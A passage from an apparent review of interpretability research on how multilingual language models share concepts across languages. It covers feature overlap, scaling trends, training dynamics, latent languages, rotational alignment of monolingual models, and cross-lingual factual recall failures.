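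Some features, such as those that respond to commas, are active on almost any text, so they would appear in both lists even if the two paragraphs had nothing in common. The researchers therefore also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If those score 0.10, the remaining 0.15 reflects what the translations have in common. Chance could not produce a baseline this high, because two random sets of 400 and 350 features from a layer with 100,000 would share only one or two.

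The measured overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. Haiku's advantage over the smaller model was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. English and French texts can share features for names and word pieces that look the same in both. Such matches are much rarer between English and Chinese, so the larger model seems to share more than features tied to spelling.

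The score can double with fewer than twice as many shared features. In the example above, increasing the number of shared features from 150 to 250, a rise of two thirds, would raise the score to 0.50.

### Why do longer texts share more?

In September 2025, Anthropic revisited this measurement and found that the overlap increases with the length of the text. A flaw in the method could have caused the increase, because a feature counts as active if it responds even once. A faulty feature that responds at random to one token in a thousand would be active in about 10% of 100-token texts and 39% of 500-token texts. Enough features like this would make any two long texts look similar.

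The other possibility was that the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads, and that this understanding is similar in both languages. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations, then did the same with the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so faulty features should affect both equally. The last sentences shared more features across the two languages than the first sentences did.

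Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite pattern, with more overlap between their first sentences than between their last. Faulty features can't explain this either. It would make sense if the model activates fairly general features at the start of each paragraph and more specific ones as the topic becomes clear. Translations would then grow more alike, while unrelated texts would grow less alike. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary, but it means that a fair comparison between models has to use texts of the same length.

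### Twenty-one models from five families

Two models can't show how sharing changes with size, especially if they also differ in training text. Holmström and colleagues compared 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Their preferred measure, interlingual local overlap, needs no feature dictionary. To compute it, they first take 10,000 tokens from each of ten languages and find the five nearest neighbours of each token's hidden state.

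For each language, B is the share of tokens with at least three other languages among their five neighbours. R is the share of the other nine languages that appear at least once among the neighbours of any of its tokens. The score combines the two:

score = 2BR / (B + R)

The researchers average this over the languages and take the layer with the highest result. With so many tokens, R can easily reach 1. When it does, a score of 0.40 means a quarter of the tokens have such mixed neighbours, and 0.66 means about half do.

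The table compares the smallest and largest models in the four families that come in several sizes. OPT and XGLM are older families from Meta. The last column shows the change in score per tenfold increase in size.

| Family | Training languages | Smallest model | Largest model | Change per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | mostly English | 0.09 (125M) | 0.15 (6.7B) | +0.03 |
| BLOOM | 46 | 0.25 (560M) | 0.40 (7.1B) | +0.14 |
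| Qwen3 | 119 | 0.35 (0.6B) | 0.66 (14B) | +0.23 |
| XGLM | 30 | 0.26 (564M) | 0.24 (7.5B) | −0.02 |

Within OPT, BLOOM and Qwen3, scores rose with model size at every step. This supports Anthropic's finding with a quite different method. But the rate of increase differs sevenfold between OPT and Qwen3, so there is no single scaling law for sharing. The gains also shrink as models get larger. Qwen3's score rises from 0.35 to 0.54 between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 0.63 to 0.66 between 8 and 14 billion.

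SmolLM3 has the highest score, 0.70, with only 3 billion parameters, so size is not the best guide to which model shares most. Qwen3-1.7B also scores well above BLOOM-7.1B, perhaps because its training data contained about 36 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as BLOOM's.

A larger model can appear to share less, as in XGLM, where neighbour overlap rises to 0.44 at 4.5 billion parameters and then drops to 0.24 at 7.5 billion. The largest model still predicts text better in all ten languages. When the researchers trained both models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, the larger one also did better, averaging about 0.60 against 0.55. This training raised its overlap by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the task, whereas the typical change across all models was 0.02. The largest XGLM may therefore have had shared structure that the neighbour measure did not detect until after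 this training.

Other measures show a weaker trend or none. BLOOM's average CKA score rises only from 0.66 in its smallest model to 0.68 in its largest. In the experiments on verb endings, attention heads became more similar between languages as size increased in only some model families. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found somewhat stronger and more stable overlap in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, but only for features that respond to toxic text.

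Behavioural tests also suggest diminishing returns. In *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), larger models in every family transferred knowledge between languages better, but each further increase in size tended to help less.

### The effect of the feature dictionary

The comparison behind Anthropic's claim also depends on the two dictionaries used to count the features. Bogdanov and Huang found huge differences between models of similar size when they counted how many of the 128 active features two languages shared on the same mathematics problem:

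| Model | Shared features, depending on layer |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | from 11–15% up to 50–62% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

The two Qwen3 models followed nearly the same path through the layers, even though one is more than twice the size of the other. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale.

But the amount of data used to train the dictionaries may explain part of the difference. The researchers used only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 202 for Qwen3-4B and 60 for Llama. Each layer had its own dictionary, and Llama's were trained on an average of about 46,000 hidden states, compared with about 390,000 for Qwen3-4B's. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma's dictionaries had only about 120,000 on average.

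*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found much less overlap in other Gemma-3 models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the features at the end of an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average intersection over union of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. On this measure, sharing 90% of 128 features would score 0.82. The two studies used different texts, model sizes, and dictionaries, so neither result shows how much Gemma models in general share across languages.

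Karne also changed the dictionary while keeping the model and the sentences the same. A dictionary with 16 times as many features gave lower overlap throughout, perhaps because it split more of the shared concepts into separate features for each language. Anthropic's comparison could understate Haiku's advantage if Haiku had the more detailed dictionary, or overstate it if the smaller model's dictionary captured its shared concepts less well.

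The numbers varied, but Karne found the same overall pattern in Gemma-3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, although the results were noisier in the smallest. Even the 1-billion-parameter model has features that respond to the same meaning in English and Russian.

### Neurons and features that merge during training

Following one model through training avoids some of these problems, because the architecture and the mixture of languages stay the same. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, using saved versions of BLOOM-560M. They took 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected sentences with and without each one. In every language, they picked the 500 feed-forward neurons whose activity best separated the two groups.

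Early in training, different languages mostly relied on different neurons. By step 400,000, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 neurons, or roughly 83. Two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 neurons would share only two or three. The shared neurons were mostly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. BLOOM-7.1B showed the same trends.

The researchers also activated a concept's neurons and let the model write with no prompt to suggest a topic or language. At step 10,000, the neurons found for "earthquake" in Spanish text made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, neurons found in the same way mostly led to English text about earthquakes, so they still represented the concept but no longer determined the language.

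However, the model then wrote mostly in English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training text, and neurons identified from Swahili text never made it write in Swahili. A model can represent a concept in a shared form and still have trouble expressing it in a less common language.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) traced individual features in a BLOOM model with about a billion parameters. They trained a crosscoder, which reads the middle-layer states from several saved versions of the model at once and finds a single set of features for all of them. Each version has its own decoder, which turns the features back into that version's hidden state. A separate sparse autoencoder for each stage of training would have produced a separate set of features, making it hard to tell whether a feature had survived from one stage to the next.

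To find out when a feature mattered, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's choice of verb form at each stage. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sizes of these effects after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, then the feature's relative importance at the first stage is:

E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃)

A feature that recognised the main verb in English had values of 0.78, 0.14 and 0.07, so it mattered mainly at the start. One that recognised words such as "that", "who" and Spanish "que" in five languages had values of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32, so it remained useful throughout. At the first stage, many grammatical features worked in only one language, while punctuation features already worked in several. Multilingual features became more common later.

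The team then compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens and was much higher by 341 billion. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two stages, so the model's internal representation of grammar kept changing after it had largely learned the task.

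Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, possibly because of their scripts or grammar. A Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object, depending on the verb's aspect, which marks whether an action is complete. The important Hindi features contained more information about aspect and objects, and most of the ones shared with other languages were for punctuation or brackets. This result comes from ten features per language in one layer, so Hindi may share more in other layers.

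### Gradual growth or a sudden change?

Körner and colleagues repeated their patching experiments on versions of EuroLLM saved during training. They found that shared concepts appeared early and that alignment was better for languages that made up more of the training text.

Holmström and colleagues describe the growth in BLOOM as an abrupt transition. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the share of tokens that the geometric probe assigned to the wrong language jumped from 13% to 79% between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This jump did not occur in BLOOM-560M, so sharing might require a minimum model size.

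But this probe can discard the directions in which a model records language, so the jump may partly reflect a change in those directions. The neighbour measure rose more gradually in BLOOM, and Riemenschneider and Frank found growing numbers of shared neurons in the model that showed no jump. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the same size as that model, scores highly even on the geometric probe.

A model can develop shared concepts and better machinery for each language at the same time, so a rise in the number of language-specific neurons need not mean that it shares less between languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that alignment between languages emerged early and that the number of language-specific neurons tended to rise during training.

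Post-training can matter as much as model size. Instruction tuning raised BLOOM-560M's neighbour score from 0.25 to 0.37, slightly above the score of the untuned 3-billion-parameter model. It changed the scores of Qwen3 and SmolLM3 by at most 0.03, perhaps because their representations were already largely shared across languages.

### Why would a larger model share more?

Riemenschneider and Frank explain sharing as compression. A model has limited capacity, so it saves space by storing the concept of a house once instead of separately for "house", "casa" and "Haus". Early in training it can learn each language's patterns separately, but as it learns more, reusing features becomes more valuable.

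By itself, this argument seems to imply that larger models would share less, since they have more room for separate copies. Riemenschneider and Frank cite earlier work suggesting that too many parameters can harm multilingual performance. XGLM's drop at 7.5 billion parameters might fit this pattern, since that model's hidden states are twice as wide as those of the 4.5-billion-parameter version. But extra width doesn't generally reduce sharing. Qwen3's overlap keeps rising as its hidden states grow from 1,024 numbers to 5,120.

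A larger model still benefits from sharing concepts across languages as long as it has more useful things to learn. Suppose a model has space for 100,000 concepts and learns ten languages. It can store 10,000 concepts per language if each language has its own copies, or all 100,000 if the languages share them perfectly. A model ten times as large could store 100,000 concepts per language without sharing, or a million with it. Sharing would still help this larger model if its training text contained millions of facts and distinctions that help to predict the next word.

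Sharing also reduces the amount of training data a model needs in each language. A model that sees little Chinese can learn a concept mainly from English and then use it to predict Chinese text. This helps even when the model has ample capacity, because adding parameters doesn't add Chinese text to the training data.

Small or barely trained models may also have fewer concepts to share across languages. Bayazit and colleagues followed Pythia, a model trained mostly on English, through its training and found that many of its early features recognised pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later features recognised broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. A feature for groups of people could work in any language, including Chinese, where a feature for "-ans" is useless. Some of the growth in sharing may therefore come from models learning more abstract features, which they would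 do even if trained on only one language.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides evidence for this last explanation from models that each learned a single language, and so could not save space by sharing features between languages. As the training text for each model grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, the models' representations of translated sentences became more similar, while the similarity for mismatched sentences stayed near zero.

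## Does a shared space need English, or joint training at all?

Most of the models described so far were trained on more English than any other language, so their shared representations might have formed around English. Baichuan-2, whose middle layers favoured Chinese words even for English text, and BLOOM suggest otherwise, but they differ from Llama in much more than their mixture of languages. Harrasse and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training the same model on different mixtures.

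### One model, five mixtures

They trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with 177.6 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 68.5 million parameters on simple stories translated into all five languages. They also trained a 12-layer model on equal amounts of the four other languages, with no English.

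They then fitted cross-layer transcoders to the models. The transcoders saw equal amounts of each language, because one trained mainly on English might find mainly English features. For each feature, the researchers counted the short text sequences in each language on which it was active and turned the counts into shares. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, the same measure that Tang and colleagues used to find language-specific neurons, so a high score means that many languages use the feature. The main results use the 100 sequences on which a feature is most active. The table works out the score, in bits, for three invented features:

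| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in any language | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.32 |
| Mostly French | 1 | 1 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Only French | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers scored each layer by averaging the scores of its features, giving more weight to features that are active more often. In every 12-layer model, the average was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features in the middle layers therefore don't depend on English.

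The low values at the two ends are harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has one fully shared feature active on 1% of tokens and one French feature active on 3%. The weighted average is then only 0.58 bits, although half the features are shared. A few frequently active language-specific features could cause much of the fall in the last layers. In the first layers, many features respond to a single token, and their scores were higher when the researchers counted all sequences instead of the top 100.

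### Do the features move towards English?

Harrasse and colleagues also report that the other languages' features overlap more with those of English when English makes up more of the training text. The overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the one trained on 90%. At 20% English, the other languages overlapped more with one another (89%) than with English. That gap almost closed at 90% English, which the researchers describe as convergence towards an English-dominated set of features.

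These percentages don't fit the stated definition, which counts a feature as French only if at least half of the sequences it responds to are French. A French feature could also count as English only if exactly half of its sequences were French and the other half English, so the overlap should be close to zero. The trend may be real, but it isn't clear what the numbers measure.

Another test found no bias towards English. For each feature that contributed to a correct answer, the researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely it aligned with the feature's output direction. The answer in the prompt's language and its English translation had similar ranks throughout the network, whatever the mixture. This differs from the English phase in Llama-2, perhaps because of these models' size or their balanced tokenizer. The test also covered only the features on a few circuits, whereas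 the logit lens uses the whole hidden state.

### Is sharing a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property" rather than a result of English dominance. The model trained without English supports their view that English dominance isn't the cause. It is much less certain that the shared space comes from the architecture, which they varied far less than the training text.

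Their 4-layer models scored about the same in every layer, even though they were also transformers. The researchers suggest that the pattern appears only above a minimum model size. But these models also learned from stories instead of web text, so depth, size or data could explain the difference.

The researchers tested only one model they hadn't trained, Llama-3.2-1B, which is larger than any of theirs. Its score also rose in the middle layers, but it jumped in the last layer, where it should have fallen. They think some weakly active features in their transcoder may have caused the jump. This result makes it less likely that the rise is peculiar to their models, but it provides little evidence about models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

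The architecture may make sharing possible, but a model still has to learn it during training. In BLOOM-560M, languages shared few neurons early in training and many more later, though the architecture stayed the same. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* likewise reports that models gradually develop a small core of language-agnostic parameters.

### Late language features and missing concepts

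In these models, the output language depends mainly on a small group of features in the last layers. Each feature is active on at least half of the tokens in its language, so it marks the language rather than any particular word. The input tokens and the features in the first layers drive its activity almost directly.

Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late features to zero and added another language's, at the levels they had on a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved well up the ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing other features or searching for the right strength. The dominant language had fewer of these features than the others, which fits the idea that English is a default that needs less active support.

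The researchers also examined questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in other languages. One prompt asked for the opposite of "men". In the model with 90% English, the Arabic prompt did not activate a group of features for men and women that was active in most of the other languages. The group appeared in Arabic once the share of English fell to 50%. Where the group was missing or weak, a competing circuit tended to copy "men" from the prompt. Strengthening the group and suppressing the copying circuit corrected the answer in every failed example.

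This repair is limited evidence about what caused the mistake, because the researchers tried strengths of up to 30 and chose the ones that worked best. A strong enough push towards "women" could produce that word whatever the cause. The repair does show that the later layers can turn the shared concept into the right Arabic word.

The model trained on equal amounts of every language also failed on the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all". Strengthening the features that promote the word for sports corrected this answer too. The researchers partly attribute this failure to the tokenizer, which splits many Arabic words into meaningless pieces that the first layers have to reassemble. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the link from its tokens to the features for the answer (a correlation of −0.82, though from only a few languages).

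### Which latent language does a Japanese model have?

The model without English had no dominant language, so it can't show what happens when a different language takes English's place. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on two models built for Japanese. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on text that was 49% Japanese and 46% English. Swallow started as Llama-2 and was then trained on more text, 90% of it Japanese. According to *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, this second stage used 100 billion tokens, compared with Llama-2's original two trillion. Japanese therefore made up only about 4% of Swallow's total training text.

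The team chose 166 words that Japanese and Chinese write differently, such as 準備 and 准备 for "preparation". Many of these words have several tokens, so the team multiplied the token probabilities. If a layer gives the first token a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.4 given the first, the word's probability is 0.2.

When the models filled a gap in a Japanese sentence, Llama-2 used English as its latent language, as usual. LLM-jp-3 favoured Japanese from early on and showed hardly any English, while Swallow used both languages. In most of the models adapted from English to Chinese, French or Arabic, English remained the stronger of the two latent languages. So later training on another language adds a latent language without removing the old one.

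In translation between two other languages, the latent language depended on both the source and the target. Japanese was more prominent in the earlier middle layers if the source was Chinese, and in the later ones if the target was Chinese. French had the same effect on English. When LLM-jp-3 translates from French into Chinese, English can therefore become prominent first, then Japanese, and finally Chinese. Zhong and colleagues call this a "Probabilistic Cascade" and also saw it in Baichuan-2. Swallow more often showed English and Japanese together.

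The source language's influence may also explain an exception in the earlier version of the study. Swallow showed more Japanese when translating from Chinese into French than from French into Chinese, even though Chinese is closer to Japanese than French is. The researchers suspected that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but a Chinese source would be enough to make Japanese more prominent.

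This pattern fits a shared space in which the nearest words depend on the context, but a single fixed pivot can't produce it. However, the similarity that matters here may be in script rather than meaning or grammar. Many Chinese and Japanese characters are identical or variants of each other, and the study's most informative comparisons depend on that pair of languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) could not separate Chinese from Japanese tokens and counted both as non-English. It found that Qwen-3 shifted to English in earlier layers than two models specialised for Japanese, but it examined only the first token of the models' written reasoning.

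The latent language might also influence which facts a model retrieves. Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Llama-2's middle layers pointed to "English", "Japanese" appeared as a candidate in later ones, and the model answered "English". Both Japanese models settled on "Japanese" in much earlier layers. Over 49 such questions, Llama-2 favoured American answers in most of its middle layers. But the Japanese models were also trained on far more text about Japan, and on more text by people for whom "our country" means Japan. Either difference could explain their better answers even if the latent language had no effect.

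### Rotating one model onto another

All these models learned several languages with the same parameters, but the single-language models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* share neither parameters nor vocabulary. Most of the experiments use the Goldfish models with 125 million parameters. A check of the training text for the eight main languages other than English found that at most 0.1% of the lines were in English.

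At the last layer, CKA scores between pairs of these models averaged 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for mismatched ones. The gap was similar, 0.71 against 0.18, for five models with about a billion parameters from different research groups. Those models differed in architecture as well as language, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the text rather than from one design.

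CKA ignores rotation, so the next step was to look for the rotation that connects two models. Let X be a table with one row for each English sentence, containing the English model's hidden state, and let Y contain the French model's states for the translations in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix W that brings the two tables as close together as possible:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

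The condition means that W can only rotate or reflect the states, so it can't stretch them or change the angles between them. The best W can be calculated exactly from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches. Leaving out Σ gives W = UVᵀ.

In an invented example, an English model represents a sentence about a flower as (1, 0) and one about a dog as (0, 1). A French model represents their translations as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps both English states exactly onto the French ones. If the English state for a new sentence about snow is (0.6, 0.8), the same turn gives a predicted French state of (−0.8, 0.6). Without the turn, the English state and the predicted French state have a cosine of 0, as if the sentences were unrelated.

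The real test works the same way, with 768 numbers per state and about 5,000 pairs of sentences for each pair of languages. The researchers fitted W on 80% of the pairs, then tried to match the remaining sentences with their translations. With the rotation, the nearest state belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible mappings came closer to the target states on average but found the right translation less often, at about 81%. Wu, Conneau and colleagues had already aligned separately trained BERT models with a linear map, but they had not tested whether one model could use the other's states.

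### Can the German model use an English state?

To find out, the researchers ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and took its hidden states at "France". They then gave the German model a German version of the prompt about a different country. At that country's name, they replaced the German model's states with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer onward, and checked whether the German word for Paris became more probable.

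Rotated English states raised the probability in 85% of 870 combinations of countries. States from the German model did so in 98%, and random states in about half. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the success rate of rotated English states ranged from 66% to 85%. The rotation was fitted on whole sentences, not on countries and capitals, so it carries over to a task it was not fitted for.

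The German figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the starting layer that worked best. With a fixed starting layer, it was 80%. They also counted a success whenever the new capital became more probable, even if the model would not have given it as the answer. With a more flexible mapping, the probabilities of both the new capital and the original one rose, often more for the original.

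English states without the rotation did worse than random states. The need for a rotation is the main difference between spaces that can be aligned and a space that is shared. In Llama-2, Dumas and colleagues could copy a state from a German prompt into a French one unchanged, because the same later layers process both languages. The German Goldfish model can use an English state only after someone has computed the rotation from thousands of translated sentences.

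The models largely learn the relationships between concepts from separate texts, so joint training seems to matter less for those relationships than for giving the concepts the same directions. The evidence for usable alignment comes only from the small Goldfish models, because the researchers tested the billion-parameter models only for similarity. In preliminary work, they also joined two Goldfish models into a bilingual system that performs almost as well as one trained on both languages.

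## Why can a model know something in one language and miss it in another?

A multilingual model often fails to give a fact in Chinese or Swahili that it learned from English text, even though, unlike the single-language Goldfish models, it uses the same parameters for all its languages. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in its middle layers.

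### How large is the gap?

Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave four open-weight models the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The table shows the percentage that each model solved in four of them:

| Model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 91.6 | 77.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 92.4 | 75.6 | 84.4 |
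| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.2 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 | 54.8 |

All four models did best in English. The amount of training text is unlikely to explain how the other languages ranked, since Gemma-3 did better in Swahili than in Japanese. Qwen2.5 solved 82% of the problems in Bengali but 64% in French, so the translations or the software that detects the answer may also affect the scores. None of the four is among the strongest current models, which may have smaller gaps between languages.

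Models are also inconsistent across languages on factual questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. Larger models are more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still do noticeably better in some languages than in others. A test can be too easy to reveal a gap. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models solve simple algorithmic tasks almost perfectly in every language, and differences appear only at intermediate complexity.

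### Where does the answer get lost?

To answer a factual question, a model has to interpret the question, retrieve the fact and express it in the right language. It can fail at any of these steps.

*Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) uses a reading test that comes close to isolating the model's understanding of the question. A passage contains the answer, so the model doesn't have to remember the fact, and it answers by choosing a numbered option, so it doesn't have to write in the language. Qwen3-4B was right on 46% of questions in Urdu and Yoruba and 85% with English translations, so most of its errors came from not understanding the text. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 44% either way, which is hard to explain because it scored 82% on English versions of the same questions when they came from better-resourced languages.

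Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, used activation patching to find out which steps of retrieval depend on the language. They copied the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt into a prompt in another language. Two examples with the English prompt "France's capital is" illustrate what happened in XGLM-7.5B and EuroLLM-9B:

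| Layer of the copy | Spanish prompt | Answer | What the copied state had fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | The official language of France is | "París" (Spanish) | what to look up |
| Later | The capital of Germany is | "Berlin" (English) | what to look up, and the output language |

In the middle layers, the state contains the relation, "capital of", but neither the country nor the output language. The output language appears in the state just before the model retrieves the answer. A relation taken from an English prompt also works on a country named in Spanish, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that subjects and relations are largely independent of language, while the final retrieval is language-specific. This is compatible with the patching results on word translation, where the output language also took effect before the concept. In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, the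 relation and the output language appear at about the same layers.

The patching covered only facts that the models recalled correctly, so the experiment shows how recall works when it succeeds. EuroLLM had 2,332 such facts in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese.

Wang and colleagues studied failures by asking Llama-2-7B about 2,619 facts in 12 languages. It answered 81% correctly in English, 63% in Japanese and 54% in Chinese. They required the whole answer to be correct, not just its first token. From about layer 12 of 32, the right answer rose in the lens's ranking, both in English and in the language of the question, even when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, a wrong answer came to rank above the right one in the last few layers, where the model switches to the output language.

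If the last layers cause the errors, skipping them should help. The team replaced the layers after layer 30 with a linear map for each language:

f(h) = Wh + b

They estimated W and b from questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, and a similar map raised it from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM-560M. But the map also raised Llama-2's accuracy in English, from 81.4% to 85.1%, and in BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. An English answer needs no switch to another language, so part of the benefit must have another cause. Still, Chinese and Japanese gained about twice as much as English in Llama-2, as one would expect if the switch is harder for them.

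Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that most errors start earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. Out of every 100 questions, it answered about 21 correctly. On about 17, the right English answer ranked first around layer 21, but the model still gave a wrong answer. On the other 62, the right English answer never ranked first.

The two studies examined different errors. Wang and colleagues focused on facts that the model knew in English, while the 62 may include facts it doesn't know in any language. Both studies relied on the logit lens, which would miss an answer in a form it can't decode.

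Lu and colleagues reduced both kinds of error. When the model's intermediate English answer was right, its final answer was right 40% of the time, but when asked only to translate the right English answer, it succeeded 56% of the time. They took the average difference between the model's hidden states on translation prompts and on factual questions, and added this vector at layer 21, which raised the 40% to 68%. A second vector, made from prompts with solved examples, improved the retrieval of the fact. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, so the model had been failing to use knowledge it already had.

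### One fact or two?

Experiments on finished models can't show why a fact becomes shared between languages or stays separate. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a team at Google DeepMind trained small models from scratch, most with about two million parameters. The training text, written in two artificial languages, stated when and where invented people were born and died. Each language was a set of random word sequences with slots for the names, cities and years, which were the same in both languages. Up to 30% of the facts appeared in both languages, and the rest in only one.

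Every model learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language they were stated in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. The models with poor transfer went through an early phase in which their hidden states grouped by language instead of by fact. Such a model effectively has to learn each fact separately in each language.

The team measured this with a language unification score, averaged over facts:

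sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here X and Y are the sets of states for one fact in the two languages, and sim is the average cosine similarity. If different wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.75. Across training runs, the score correlated with recall in the other language at 0.97.

One of two properties of the data that made separation more likely is how much the language reveals about the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess a birthplace before it has learned the fact. The researchers added the same new facts to the training text in two ways, either making each city and year equally common in both languages or increasing the existing differences. Transfer was worse when the differences were larger, even if no fact appeared in both languages.

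The other property is how easily a model can tell the languages apart. With whole-word tokens, almost every word identified the language. When the models read single characters, they needed several of them to identify the language, and transfer improved. Writing one language in lower case and the other in capitals made transfer worse again, although the words were the same. Training for ten times as long or on ten times as many facts didn't help, and model size made little difference.

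There is some evidence that this applies to real languages. Four open-weight models gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that share more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But shared tokens explained almost none of the variation in transfer from Japanese or Chinese. Names also looked the same in both artificial languages, so the model never had to connect two forms of a name, as real models must with 加拿大 and "Canada".

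### Removing facts from Persian text

A model that answers correctly in Persian may have read the fact in Persian, so the answer doesn't prove that the fact came from English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that in each language, models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the training text.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, therefore removed facts from the Persian training text. They took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English to reduce forgetting. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts. They then checked which of five sentences the model gave the highest probability, such as sentences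 stating that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, Berlin or another city. A large majority of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over to Persian.

Weaker tests made transfer look better. Deleting only the sentences that named both Einstein and Princeton left some evidence of the fact in the text. Wrong options chosen at random were also easy to reject without knowing the fact, because a Persian name, for example, suggests an Iranian city. Facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text, hardly transferred. The model was small and learned Persian after English, so larger models trained on both from the start may do better.

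Local facts seem to transfer less well between languages than general skills. Takase and Honda compared Qwen2.5-32B with Sarashina2.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters trained on a large amount of Japanese. Sarashina answered 52% of the questions correctly in a test of Japanese culture, against 35% for Qwen. On mathematics problems in Japanese, Qwen scored 82% against Sarashina's 60%.

### Does a fairer tokenizer help?

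Tokenizers often have few tokens for less common languages. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with about a billion parameters each to see how this affects sharing between languages. Every tokenizer had about 64,000 tokens, but the least fair one divided them among 419 languages and the others among 20, five or two. The bilingual models learned English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese.

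Fairer tokenizers improved alignment, which is the share of sentences whose closest match in the other language is their translation. In the English–German models, alignment first reached 90% in layer 10 of 16 with the two-language tokenizer and in layer 13 with the 419-language one.

The languages also shared more of the neurons that store facts. The researchers switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language and measured how much this harmed the same answer in the other. They divided this by the harm from switching off the second language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. With the least fair tokenizer, this ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. The two-language tokenizers raised it to 0.56 and 0.33, respectively, but made little difference for Chinese.

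Transfer did not improve. The researchers compared each bilingual model with a model that had seen the same amount of the target language and nothing else:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

L is the validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. If adding English lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.98, transfer is 2%. Transfer from English averaged −0.55%, and every tokenizer was within half a percentage point of that average. French benefited from English, while Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse with English than without it.

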